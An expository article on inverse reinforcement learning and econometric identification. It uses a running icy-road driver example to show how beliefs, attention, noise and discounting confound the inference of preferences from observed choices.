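# Inferring preferences, beliefs and attention from behaviour: what observed choices can and cannot identify

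## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inferring preferences from behaviour means using what a person does to work out what she wants. Economists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all study versions of this problem. It is hard for all of them because a person's actions also depend on what she believes and notices, and an observer sees only her actions.

A driver who comes to an icy patch in the road and drives straight over it may like the risk, or at least not mind it. She may think the ice is safe, or she may not have seen it. An observer at the roadside would see the same behaviour in each case, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to predict how she will drive next time, warn her, or judge whether crossing was good for her.

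### The driver's choice as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Its *states* are the situations the driver can be in: approaching the ice, safely past it, or in the ditch. Its *actions* are the things she can do, which in this case are crossing the ice or taking a side road around it. Its *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Suppose crossing lands her in the ditch one time in ten, and the side road always gets her safely past.

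The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Say that taking the side road has a reward of −2 because of the lost time, crossing itself has a reward of 0, and getting towed out of the ditch has a reward of −30. (All these numbers are invented.) Finally, a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. Let γ be 0.9.

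The driver's *policy* is the observable probability that she takes each action in each state. The *value* of an action, written Q\*(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards she can expect if she chooses as well as possible from then on. The side road has a value of −2, and crossing has a value of 0.9 × 0.1 × (−30) = −2.7. A perfectly rational driver with these rewards would therefore take the side road every time.

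People are less consistent than that, and most models of them allow for some noise. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational rule, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a form of noisy optimality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The number β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 1 the driver crosses about one time in three. At β = 5 she crosses about three times in a hundred, and as β approaches zero her chance of crossing approaches one half. Mistakes that lead to larger losses are rarer. If the ditch meant a loss of 300 instead of 30, she would hardly ever cross, even at β = 1.

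### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers the reward function. An explainer on LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with first posing the problem in 1998. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the form that later work starts from, in which the observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, sees optimal behaviour, and must find the reward function it optimises.

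Taken literally, that statement allows only one of the three explanations for the driver's behaviour. If she is optimal and knows the road, then crossing shows that she doesn't much mind the ditch. Ng and Russell also saw that, even under these assumptions, many reward functions fit any given policy. One of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) notes.

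For some purposes, it is enough to copy the driver's policy without inferring the preferences behind it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. Under this assumption, a learner that accumulates the same features in the same amounts does as well as the expert, even if it hasn't found the right weights.

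A copy of the driver's policy fails when the situation changes. Suppose the council grits the road, which cuts the chance of ending up in the ditch from one in ten to one in a hundred. The copy still predicts that she will cross one time in three, whereas her reward function, combined with the Boltzmann rule and the new odds, predicts that she will cross about 85% of the time.

Economists rely on this kind of prediction for policies that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economics and machine learning treat the problem, gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, leaving little past variation to extrapolate from. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what they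 would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Whether people are better off is a judgement about welfare, and a model that only imitates their behaviour gives no basis for it.

Helping people also requires knowing their preferences. Rawat and Rust report that a team working on Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and that recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%. In the driver's case, the right help depends on which explanation is true. A passenger should shout if he knows that the driver dreads the ditch and hasn't seen the ice, but shouting would only annoy her if she enjoys sliding.

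Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. Inferring the demonstrator's real preferences hardly matters when inverse reinforcement learning is used only for imitation, but it is the whole purpose of using the method to understand a person.

### Identification and estimation

*Identification* concerns whether the observer could ever tell the explanations apart. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many meanings in econometrics, bases its definition on what one could know from unlimited data of the type one has. A quantity is *identifiable* if, under the assumed model, such data would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if they would only narrow it to a set of possibilities. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

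*Estimation* is the separate task of getting close to the answer with finite data. The observer has a rough idea of how often the driver crosses after ten icy mornings, and a very good one after ten thousand. But even if he knew the frequency exactly, under the Boltzmann rule he could work out only a single number from it, β times the difference in value between crossing and going round. That number depends on her dislike of the ditch, her dislike of delay, her estimate of the ice, her discount factor and β itself. Several combinations of these produce the same frequency, so watching her for more mornings at the same patch won't show him which combination is right.

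Economists met this problem early. Lewbel recounts how Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More price and quantity data of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve, but not of the demand curve.

The driver's noise is an example of observational equivalence. When she crosses one time in three, she may be making slips, which is the reading in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which used the Boltzmann rule to turn an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. Economists who study dynamic choice tend to say instead that she always does what is best given private reasons that vary from morning to morning, such as being late. She may also randomise on purpose because she places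 some value on being unpredictable. Only the first reading treats any of her crossings as mistakes, but when she has only one choice to make, all three can give the same formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that hidden reasons and deliberate randomness remain indistinguishable over long sequences of choices as well, provided that the hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution and the two models share a scale.

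The gap between data and unknowns widens quickly as problems get larger. With ten states and two actions, a policy has ten free parameters, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it have a little over two hundred, by Rawat and Rust's count. Something other than the data, usually an assumption, has to make up the difference. Lewbel insists that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment, so a claim that behaviour identifies preferences is incomplete without the assumptions behind it.

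Skalse and Abate point out that partial identification is good enough if every candidate reward leads to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, once all the remaining candidates lead to the same road recommendation, someone who only needs to recommend a road doesn't have to narrow them down further, but that isn't enough to tell whether the driver saw the ice.

### Belief, attention and planning error

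Three things stand between the driver's reward function and her action, and each enters the calculation at a different point.

*Belief* matters because the driver acts on her own estimate of the chance of ending up in the ditch, which may differ from the true figure of one in ten. Her beliefs about what her actions lead to are her *subjective dynamics*. If she puts the chance at one in a hundred, she crosses most mornings, even though she dislikes the ditch as much as before and reasons correctly. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method that treats an agent's choices as the best ones available given how it believes the task works, even if that belief is mistaken. Much of economics instead assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is convenient because the observer can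 measure the probabilities and treat them as the driver's own, but the observer will then mistake any false belief for a strange preference. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum about the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes he knew it was closed concludes that he wanted something else, perhaps the walk.

*Attention* determines what a person includes in the problem. A driver who hasn't noticed the ice has no estimate of it. She plans with a *construal*, a simplified version of the situation that contains only what she attends to, and in hers the road is clear. Attention also determines her *consideration set*, the options she considers. If she never noticed the side road, her crossing reveals nothing about how she weighs delay against the risk of ending up in the ditch. At this one patch, a driver who missed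 the ice behaves exactly like one who saw it and thought it harmless, but a warning sign would help only the first.

*Planning error* occurs in the step from reward and belief to action. This driver sees the ice, puts the risk at one in ten, badly wants to stay out of the ditch and crosses anyway, out of habit or because she doesn't bother to think it through. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and the Boltzmann rule is one simple guess at it. A wrong guess can lead to serious mistakes about what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy optimality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The probability never became high in a model that allowed for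 hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present.

The same act can have several explanations. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want it for its side effects. A model that can't represent the first two explanations will infer that he wants the side effects. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that when a model leaves out part of a person's situation, the reward it learns can reflect her beliefs and constraints as well as her preferences. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on whether people fall short of the optimum because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

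### Four views

Researchers disagree about whether an observer can overcome these problems, and with what data. On one view, varied environments are enough. If an observer watches the same driver on gritted roads, on black ice and on roads with a longer way round, reward functions that fit the driver's behaviour on one road will fail on another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

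Others hold that behaviour alone, however varied, is never enough to identify preferences, because the observer has to infer the planner along with the reward. A driver who hates the ditch and plans badly can behave the same way as one who loves it and plans well. Skalse and Abate credit Armstrong and Mindermann with impossibility theorems for this case, in which even a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate ones. On this view, the observer also needs a *normative assumption* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation can't supply.

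Decision theorists and economists tend to be more hopeful, provided they can set the options. If they offer the driver bets on whether the ice will hold, or vary which roads she can take, her choices may reveal her beliefs, her values and what she notices, as long as those choices are consistent in certain ways.

The fourth view comes from cognitive science and emphasises the need for a good model of the mind. If a theory can predict which features of the road a driver with a given goal and limited attention would notice, an observer can measure how far a particular driver departs from that prediction.

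## How value trades off against belief and attention

These disagreements are easier to follow with the arithmetic of a single choice in view. Let *g* be what the driver gains by crossing the ice instead of going round, *p* the chance of a crash as she believes it, and *L* the loss she would suffer in one. If β is 1 and *L* already includes the discount factor, the Boltzmann rule becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cross})}{P(\text{go round})} = g - pL$$

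The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of crossing. Log-odds of 0 mean she crosses half the time, log-odds of 2 mean 88% of the time, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%. The driver described earlier had *g* = 2, *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 27 (a loss of 30, discounted by 0.9), which gives log-odds of −0.7, or crossing about a third of the time. An observer who watches for long enough learns the log-odds exactly, but the right-hand side has three unknowns.

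### Belief against value

Suppose the observer knows that *g* is 2. A confident driver puts the chance of a crash at 0.1 and would lose 20 in one. A pessimistic driver puts the chance at 0.4 but would lose only 5. For both drivers, *pL* is 2, the log-odds are 0, and the crossing rate is 0.50. The same is true of any driver whose belief and loss multiply to 2, including one who is certain she will crash but would lose only 2.

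If the true chance is 0.1, telling the gloomy driver this would raise her crossing rate to 82%, while the confident driver already knows it. An economist who assumed rational expectations would estimate the gloomy driver's loss at 20, four times its true value, and would conclude that she had nothing to learn about the chance.

Experimental economists met this problem in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, showed that selfish proposers may also offer half. He imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (selfish, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer.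 A selfish proposer offers a quarter of the money if he thinks that even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, but half if he thinks the chance rises from zero to 100% as the offer approaches half. Four of the six types, two selfish and two fair, offer exactly half. If the types are equally common, an even offer leaves an observer just as unsure about the proposer's values as before.

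Manski found a similar problem in research on education. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what more schooling would earn them. A researcher who assumes they consider their ability may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

A known change in the stakes can separate belief from value. Suppose the authorities add a penalty worth 5 to every crash. The confident driver now stands to lose 25, her expected loss rises to 2.5, and her crossing rate falls to 0.38. The gloomy driver stands to lose 10, her expected loss rises to 4, and her rate falls to 0.12. The penalty lowers the log-odds of crossing by 5*p* whatever the value of *L*, so an observer can work out the belief *p* from the drop in log-odds, and then the loss *L* from the original crossing rate.

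*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) gives a close parallel from insurance, in which households face a 5% chance of losing 10,000 and can buy full cover. Their demand fits two explanations equally well. They may weigh the 5% correctly and be very averse to risk, or they may be less averse but act as though the chance were 10%. Now suppose a regulator makes every household bear the first 2,500 of any loss. Under the paper's equations, a household that would have paid up to 1,500 for full cover will pay up to about 1,340 for the reduced cover if it is very risk-averse, and about 1,220 if it overweights the chance of loss. A regulator who chose the wrong explanation would therefore misjudge demand, even though that explanation fitted all the earlier purchases.

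The penalty works as a test only if the observer knows how much it matters to the driver. Suppose it is a £500 fine, and the observer assumes it is worth 5 units to everyone. If it is really worth 20 units to the confident driver, her log-odds fall to 2 − 0.1 × 40 = −2, and she crosses 12% of the time, the same as the gloomy driver when the fine is worth 5 units to her. The drop in log-odds identifies only the driver's belief multiplied by the value she places on the fine, so the observer still can't separate the two.

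A toll could fix the scale. Charge £50 for crossing, crash or no crash, and suppose that the worth of money is proportional to its amount. The toll costs the confident driver 2 units and the gloomy driver 0.5, with no belief involved, so their responses to it show what money is worth to each of them. The observer can then work out *p* from their responses to the fine. (This assumes that a pound matters as much to a driver in a ditch as on the road, which state-dependent utility would rule out.)

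If the reward is already known, behaviour can reveal beliefs directly. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. Given that goal and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can use the direction of serves to infer how players think it affects their chances of winning.

Even when choice data can in principle separate belief from value, doing so may take a very large number of choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choices under uncertainty and tried to recover the parameters that had produced them. Once he had fixed the scale of utility by convention, he recovered the noise parameter well. But the choices provided little information about beliefs and utilities separately, and in the combinations that remained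 plausible, changes in belief offset changes in utility. He then added gambles with stated probabilities, in which the chooser's own beliefs play no part. These gambles make the utilities identifiable, but for the same total number of choices, they narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

### Attention against value

A watchful driver always sees the ice. Her expected loss *pL* is 2, so when *g* is 2 she crosses half the time. A distracted driver notices the ice on 43% of mornings and never crosses on those mornings. On the other 57% the road looks clear, so her log-odds of crossing are *g* and she crosses 88% of the time. She therefore also crosses on half of all mornings (0.57 × 0.88 = 0.50).

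We could distinguish these drivers if roadworks lengthened the side road. When *g* rises to 4, the watchful driver crosses at a rate of 0.88 and the distracted driver at only 0.56. The distracted driver's rate can't exceed 0.57, because on the remaining mornings she stays off the ice however long the side road is.

| Gain from crossing, *g* | Watchful driver's crossing rate | Distracted driver's rate if she notices the ice 43% of the time | How often she would have to notice it to match the watchful driver |
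|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 2% |

The last column shows what goes wrong if attention can change along with *g*. Let *a*(*g*) be the share of mornings on which the distracted driver notices the ice. She matches the watchful driver at every value of *g* if

$$a(g) = \frac{e^2 - 1}{e^g + e^2}$$

This always lies between 0 and 1, so it is a possible pattern of attention, and no amount of data from longer and shorter side roads can rule it out. It is also plausible, because it falls as *g* rises, as one would expect if people in a hurry look less carefully. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) raises the same concern about differences between people, since an unobserved trait may affect both what someone wants and which options she notices. To separate attention from value in this way, the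 observer needs some reason to think that attention stays constant, or at least that it varies only within limits.

People can also overlook options, and in choice data an option that someone never considers looks just like one she would never want. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove this for shoppers whose consideration sets don't change with prices. Given any population of such shoppers, they construct another in which everyone considers every product and buys the same things at every price. For each shopper, they map the utilities of the products she considers into the range between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and give the products she overlooks utilities between −2 and −1. The new shopper considers the overlooked products too, but no discount will make her want them.

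That equivalence fails if everyone would take the option for a large enough payment. Suppose the council pays drivers to use the side road and keeps raising the payment. Eventually every driver who considers the side road takes it, so if the share of drivers using it levels off at 70%, the other 30% never considered it. Bhattacharya and Martin prove a general version of this result, which again requires attention to stay fixed. That is hard to believe here, because drivers would hear about a huge payment and start to consider the side road.

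For some purposes it doesn't matter which account is right. The same paper's main result is that, if consideration sets are stable, demand alone determines how much money would compensate each part of the population for a price change. An economist can work out what a car tax costs buyers without knowing whether they ignored electric cars or disliked them. Demand alone wouldn't be enough to judge an advertising campaign, which might help buyers who had overlooked the cars but would be wasted on those who disliked them.

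Even the result about taxes weakens when attention responds to price. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which everyone takes a product when it is free, and 90% still take it at any price up to some limit. The other 10%, an arbitrary share, stop considering it as soon as it costs anything. Demand would be the same whether they valued it at pennies or a fortune, so the average loss from the price rise could be almost anything. In general, Bhattacharya and Martin obtain only upper and lower bounds on the share of people whose loss stays below a given amount, and even those bounds require a limit on how many people stop considering something.

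In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) studied which deductibles households chose for car collision insurance. They assumed almost nothing about attention except that every household considered at least some minimum number of options. If there are five deductibles and a household considers at least three, its choice must be among its three favourites. This weak assumption is enough to narrow down preferences, though choices would reveal nothing if households might consider only one option. Earlier work had often produced estimates of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. In this study, low risk aversion could explain the data, with at least a quarter of households close to indifferent to risk, but only if more than three in four households had considered just some of the deductibles on offer. At least some of the risk aversion estimated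 in earlier work may therefore have been inattention to other deductibles.

### Attention as a weight

In these examples a person either notices something or doesn't, but attention can also come in degrees. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright but passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may be too busy with the cup to think about it.

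Their model describes each path τ by its features, such as how far the cup tilts and how close it comes to the laptop. Feature *i* has an amount φ_*i*(τ), a reward weight θ_*i* for how much the person cares about it, and an attention level β_*i*. This is the Boltzmann rule with a separate β for each feature:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Attention and reward weight affect choices only through their product. Someone with an attention of 1 to the laptop and a weight of −2 on closeness to it will choose every path with the same probability as someone with an attention of 0.5 and a weight of −4. Moving the laptop changes the features of the available paths, but the product is still −2 for both people, so their choices still don't distinguish them. The distracted driver's inattention was easier to identify, because missing the ice on some mornings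 was not equivalent to caring less about it every morning.

When attention is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight. A person who would be horrified by a scorched laptop, with a weight of −400, then behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about laptops. Very low attention makes the weight nearly as hard to infer. Even if the observer knew β_*i* exactly, the information in each demonstration about θ_*i* would shrink with the square of β_*i*, so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many demonstrations.

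In principle, a known penalty would work here as it did on the ice. Adding a penalty of 5 for closeness changes the product by 5β_*i*, which gives the attention if the scale is known. But anyone who hears about a penalty for going near the laptop will start watching the laptop, which changes the attention the observer set out to measure.

The observer could instead change her attention by asking her to think about the laptop in her next few demonstrations. If the product was near zero before and is clearly negative afterwards, she cares about the laptop and had been neglecting it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the scale, but the estimate of how much she cares still does, because the observer has to assume some level for her attention after the request. Merker and colleagues tried such requests with a real robot arm and chose this level using simulated demonstrators.

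### Counting the unknowns

Sequences of decisions add many more unknowns, even in a problem as small as the icy road. Suppose that the driver has two actions in each of its three states. The policy supplies one free number per state, since the probabilities of the two actions must add up to one. The quantities behind it are more numerous:

| Quantity | How to count it | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
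| Observed policy | 3 states × 1 | 3 |
| Rewards | 3 states × 2 actions | 6 |
| Believed transitions | 6 state–action pairs × 2 | 12 |
| Discount factor | | 1 |
| Total behind the policy | | 19 |

Each pair of state and action has three possible next states, but the driver's probabilities for them must sum to one, so any two determine the third. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 unknowns because it counts all three probabilities, and counts one reward per state instead of two. Under either count, three observed numbers are far too few to identify all the unknowns.

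The total of 19 also understates the number of unknowns, because it leaves out noise and attention. Noise adds one unknown, β. If the driver might consider only the first action in a state, only the second, or both, the probabilities of these three cases add two free numbers per state, which brings the total to 26.

Assumptions can remove most of the unknowns. An observer who assumes rational expectations can estimate the 12 transition probabilities by recording what happens after each action. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, six unknown rewards remain to be inferred from three observations. Instead of assuming rational expectations, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats the believed and the real probabilities as separate unknowns alongside the reward.

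The remaining gap has a precise form. Kang restates a result of Magnac and Thesmar from 2002, that under these assumptions the rewards are determined except for one free number per state. Call that number *h*(*s*). Any choice of *h* turns a reward function *r* into another that produces the same policy:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

To identify rewards from observed choices, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

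If *h* is −30 in the ditch, the same as the original driver's reward there, and 0 elsewhere, the formula moves her expected loss of 2.7 from the ditch to the crossing itself. The result describes a second driver, who doesn't mind the ditch but dislikes driving over ice. Both drivers cross one time in three. On the gritted road, however, the driver who fears the ditch crosses 85% of the time, while the one who dislikes driving over ice still crosses one time in three.

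## The case that varied environments reveal the reward

Gritting an icy road can help an observer tell whether a driver avoids it because she fears the ditch or because she dislikes driving over ice. The most optimistic view of inverse reinforcement learning generalises from cases like this. On this view, if the observer knows how a person turns values into choices and what she believes about her surroundings, he can give an exact and simple description of the set of rewards that fit her behaviour. He can also work out which further data would narrow that set to a single reward.

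### What one environment leaves open

The proofs need one change to the Boltzmann rule. So far, the value of an action has assumed that the driver will choose perfectly from then on. Suppose instead that she allows for her own variability, whether it comes from private reasons that change each morning or from a taste for being unpredictable. With β = 1, the value *V* of a state and the value *Q* of an action become

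$$V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The Boltzmann rule then simplifies to P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)). An observer who has watched for long enough knows these probabilities, so he can take logs and compare two actions in the same state:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

*V*(*s*) has dropped out. The driver's choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but they don't show how good it is to be in that state. Nor do they show how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Solving for the reward makes the gap explicit:

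$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The observer knows everything on the right except *V*. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that any choice of *V*, one number per state, gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. This is because substituting that reward into the equation for *Q* makes each *Q*(*s*, *a*) equal to ln P(*a* | *s*) plus the number chosen for that state. Since the probabilities in a state add up to one, the equation for *V* then returns the chosen number, and the policy is unchanged.

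If he chooses zero everywhere, the reward is the log of the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate always fits perfectly. It amounts to assuming that the driver likes each action exactly as much as her habits suggest and that she ignores the consequences.

Replacing *V* with *V* − *h* gives the formula at the end of the last section, in which *h* was an arbitrary number for each state. This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*, after work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. It does not affect behaviour because the changes cancel over time. Each morning the driver loses *h* for the state she is in and gains γ*h* for the state she moves to. The next morning she loses *h* for that same state, which discounting turns into a loss of γ*h*, cancelling the earlier gain. The only change left is the loss of *h* for her starting state, which her choices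 cannot affect.

### A second environment

Now suppose the observer watches the same driver, with the same reward function, in a second environment. He gets a second equation for the same *r*, with its own unknown *V*. Cao and colleagues ask when the two equations together leave no room for shaping. Let *h*₁ be a change to the values in the first environment and *h*₂ a change in the second. Both changes must alter the reward in the same way, so for every state and action

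$$h_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\,h_1(s') = h_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\,h_2(s')$$

If every solution is constant across states, the two policies determine the reward up to an additive constant. Behaviour alone cannot identify that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what the driver does. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both.

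A two-state version of the icy road illustrates this. Each morning the driver is either on the road or in the ditch. On the road she can cross the ice or go round, and going round always keeps her on the road. In the ditch she can only wait for a tow, which puts her back on the road the next morning. Crossing lands her in the ditch one time in ten on the icy road and one time in a hundred on the gritted road. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments.

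The equation for going round makes *h*₁ and *h*₂ equal on the road, so we can subtract that constant and set both to zero there. Let *x* and *y* be their values in the ditch. Two equations remain:

- Crossing: 0.9 × 0.1 × *x* = 0.9 × 0.01 × *y*, so *y* = 10*x*.
- Waiting in the ditch: *x* = *y*.

Only *x* = *y* = 0 satisfies both, so these two roads are enough to identify the reward.

Some changes to the road would not determine *x*. Suppose the council cuts the chance of a crash to one in twenty, but the tow company gets slower, so that a driver in the ditch has a five in nine chance of still being there the next morning. The crossing equation becomes *y* = 2*x*. The ditch equation becomes *x* = *y* − 0.9 × (5/9) × *y*, which is also *y* = 2*x*. Because the two equations are the same, *x* can be anything. Crashes are half as common, but each one keeps the driver in the ditch for twice as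 long after discounting, so crossing exposes the driver to as much discounted time in the ditch as before.

The table gives the crossing rates of the two drivers from the last section. Both get a reward of −2 for going round. One gets 0 for crossing and −30 for each morning in the ditch, and the other gets −2.7 for crossing and 0 for each morning in the ditch.

| Road | Chance of a crash | Chance of still being in the ditch next morning | Driver who fears the ditch | Driver who dislikes the ice |
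|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 10% | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| Gritted | 1% | 0% | 85% | 33% |
| Fewer crashes, slow tow | 5% | 56% | 36% | 36% |

(The rate on the icy road is slightly higher than the one in three of the single trip, because a morning in the ditch spares her that morning's drive.)

In general, there is one equation for each pair of state and action, and there are two unknowns for each state. Constants always solve the equations, so with *n* states the *rank condition* is that 2*n* − 1 of the equations are independent. Two actions per state can be enough, provided they lead to different places. The condition fails if a driver's choices have no effect on where she ends up. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. One state carries a bonus of 10,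 but the agent can't steer towards it, so it behaves just as it would without the bonus.

A pair of environments can pass the test but be of little practical use. If the council's grit only reduced the chance of a crash from 10% to 9%, the crossing equation would be *y* = 1.11*x*, which still rules out everything but zero. But the driver who fears the ditch would now cross 42% of the time and the one who dislikes the ice 36%. Telling them apart with any confidence would take several hundred mornings, whereas ten would usually be enough if the grit reduced the chance of a crash to 1%. Cao and colleagues measure this problem by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system of equations. When the ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

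Noise in the driver's choices helps identify the reward. Amin and Singh had earlier studied experts in several well-chosen environments without assuming this kind of noise, and could identify rewards only up to a shift and a scale. Under the Boltzmann rule, the scale can also be identified, because how often the driver makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses.

### Discounting and deadlines

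Two different discount factors can reveal the reward just as two different roads can. If a patient driver (γ = 0.9) and an impatient one (γ = 0.5) share a reward function and drive the same icy road, the crossing equation is 0.09*x* = 0.05*y* and the ditch equation is still *x* = *y*, so the only solution is again *x* = *y* = 0. The observer has to know both discount factors and have some reason to think the two drivers want the same things.

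Sometimes he can infer the discount factor, γ, too. For example, a single crossing might carry a 10% chance of a crash, with a penalty for crashing that lowers the driver's reward by 10. If the penalty comes the next morning, it lowers her log-odds of crossing by 10 × 0.1 × γ. If it comes a day later, it lowers them by 10 × 0.1 × γ². Dividing the second effect by the first gives γ. This assumes that she discounts each day of delay at the same rate, but people who overweight the immediate present do not. Rawat and Rust cite a more general result from Abbring and Daljord, who show that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor under rational expectations. They also cite Yao and colleagues, who show that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies rewards and discount factors together.

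A deadline can replace the second environment. If the driver hands back a company car on Friday, a crash that morning would have no later consequences for her, so her log-odds of crossing that day depend only on the immediate rewards. The driver who fears the ditch would cross 88% of the time, and the one who dislikes the ice 33%. On Thursday the ditch still matters, and the change in her log-odds between the two days shows how much.

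Kim and colleagues work out when this is enough for problems in which every action has a deterministic outcome. In these problems, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing the frequencies of two sequences reveals the difference between their totals. Recovering the individual rewards from the totals requires enough different sequences.

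If a driver has to go out every morning and come back every evening, her choices can't fully identify her reward. Adding 1 to the reward of everything she can do in the morning and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of everything she can do in the evening leaves the discounted total of every round trip unchanged. Letting her stay at home for one step removes this fixed cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the reward is identifiable over a long enough horizon exactly when no such fixed cycle exists, so one place where the agent can stay still is sufficient. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should include a spot where it can stay put.

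Cao and colleagues extend this result to uncertain outcomes. It still holds if the cycles meet similar conditions and each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

### Restricting the reward

The observer can also remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward. A common assumption in machine learning is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This assumption would rule out a driver who dislikes crossing the ice, unless being on the ice were a separate state.

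Fu and colleagues used the assumption in adversarial IRL, which learns a reward and a shaping term separately, hoping that the shaping term will absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant". When they disabled two of its legs, a policy trained by an imitation method failed completely, but an ant trained from scratch on the inferred reward found a new way to crawl.

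Kang shows that the guarantee behind this result holds only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has a deterministic outcome, the states connect to one another in the right way, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. Rawat and Rust add that economic problems rarely satisfy the first two.

Economists usually rely instead on the assumption mentioned earlier, that they know the reward of one action in every state. This *anchor action* supplies one number per state, which is exactly what the choices leave open. Kang sets out the argument, which he credits to Magnac and Thesmar. If the anchor's reward in state *s* is zero, the earlier equation for the reward becomes

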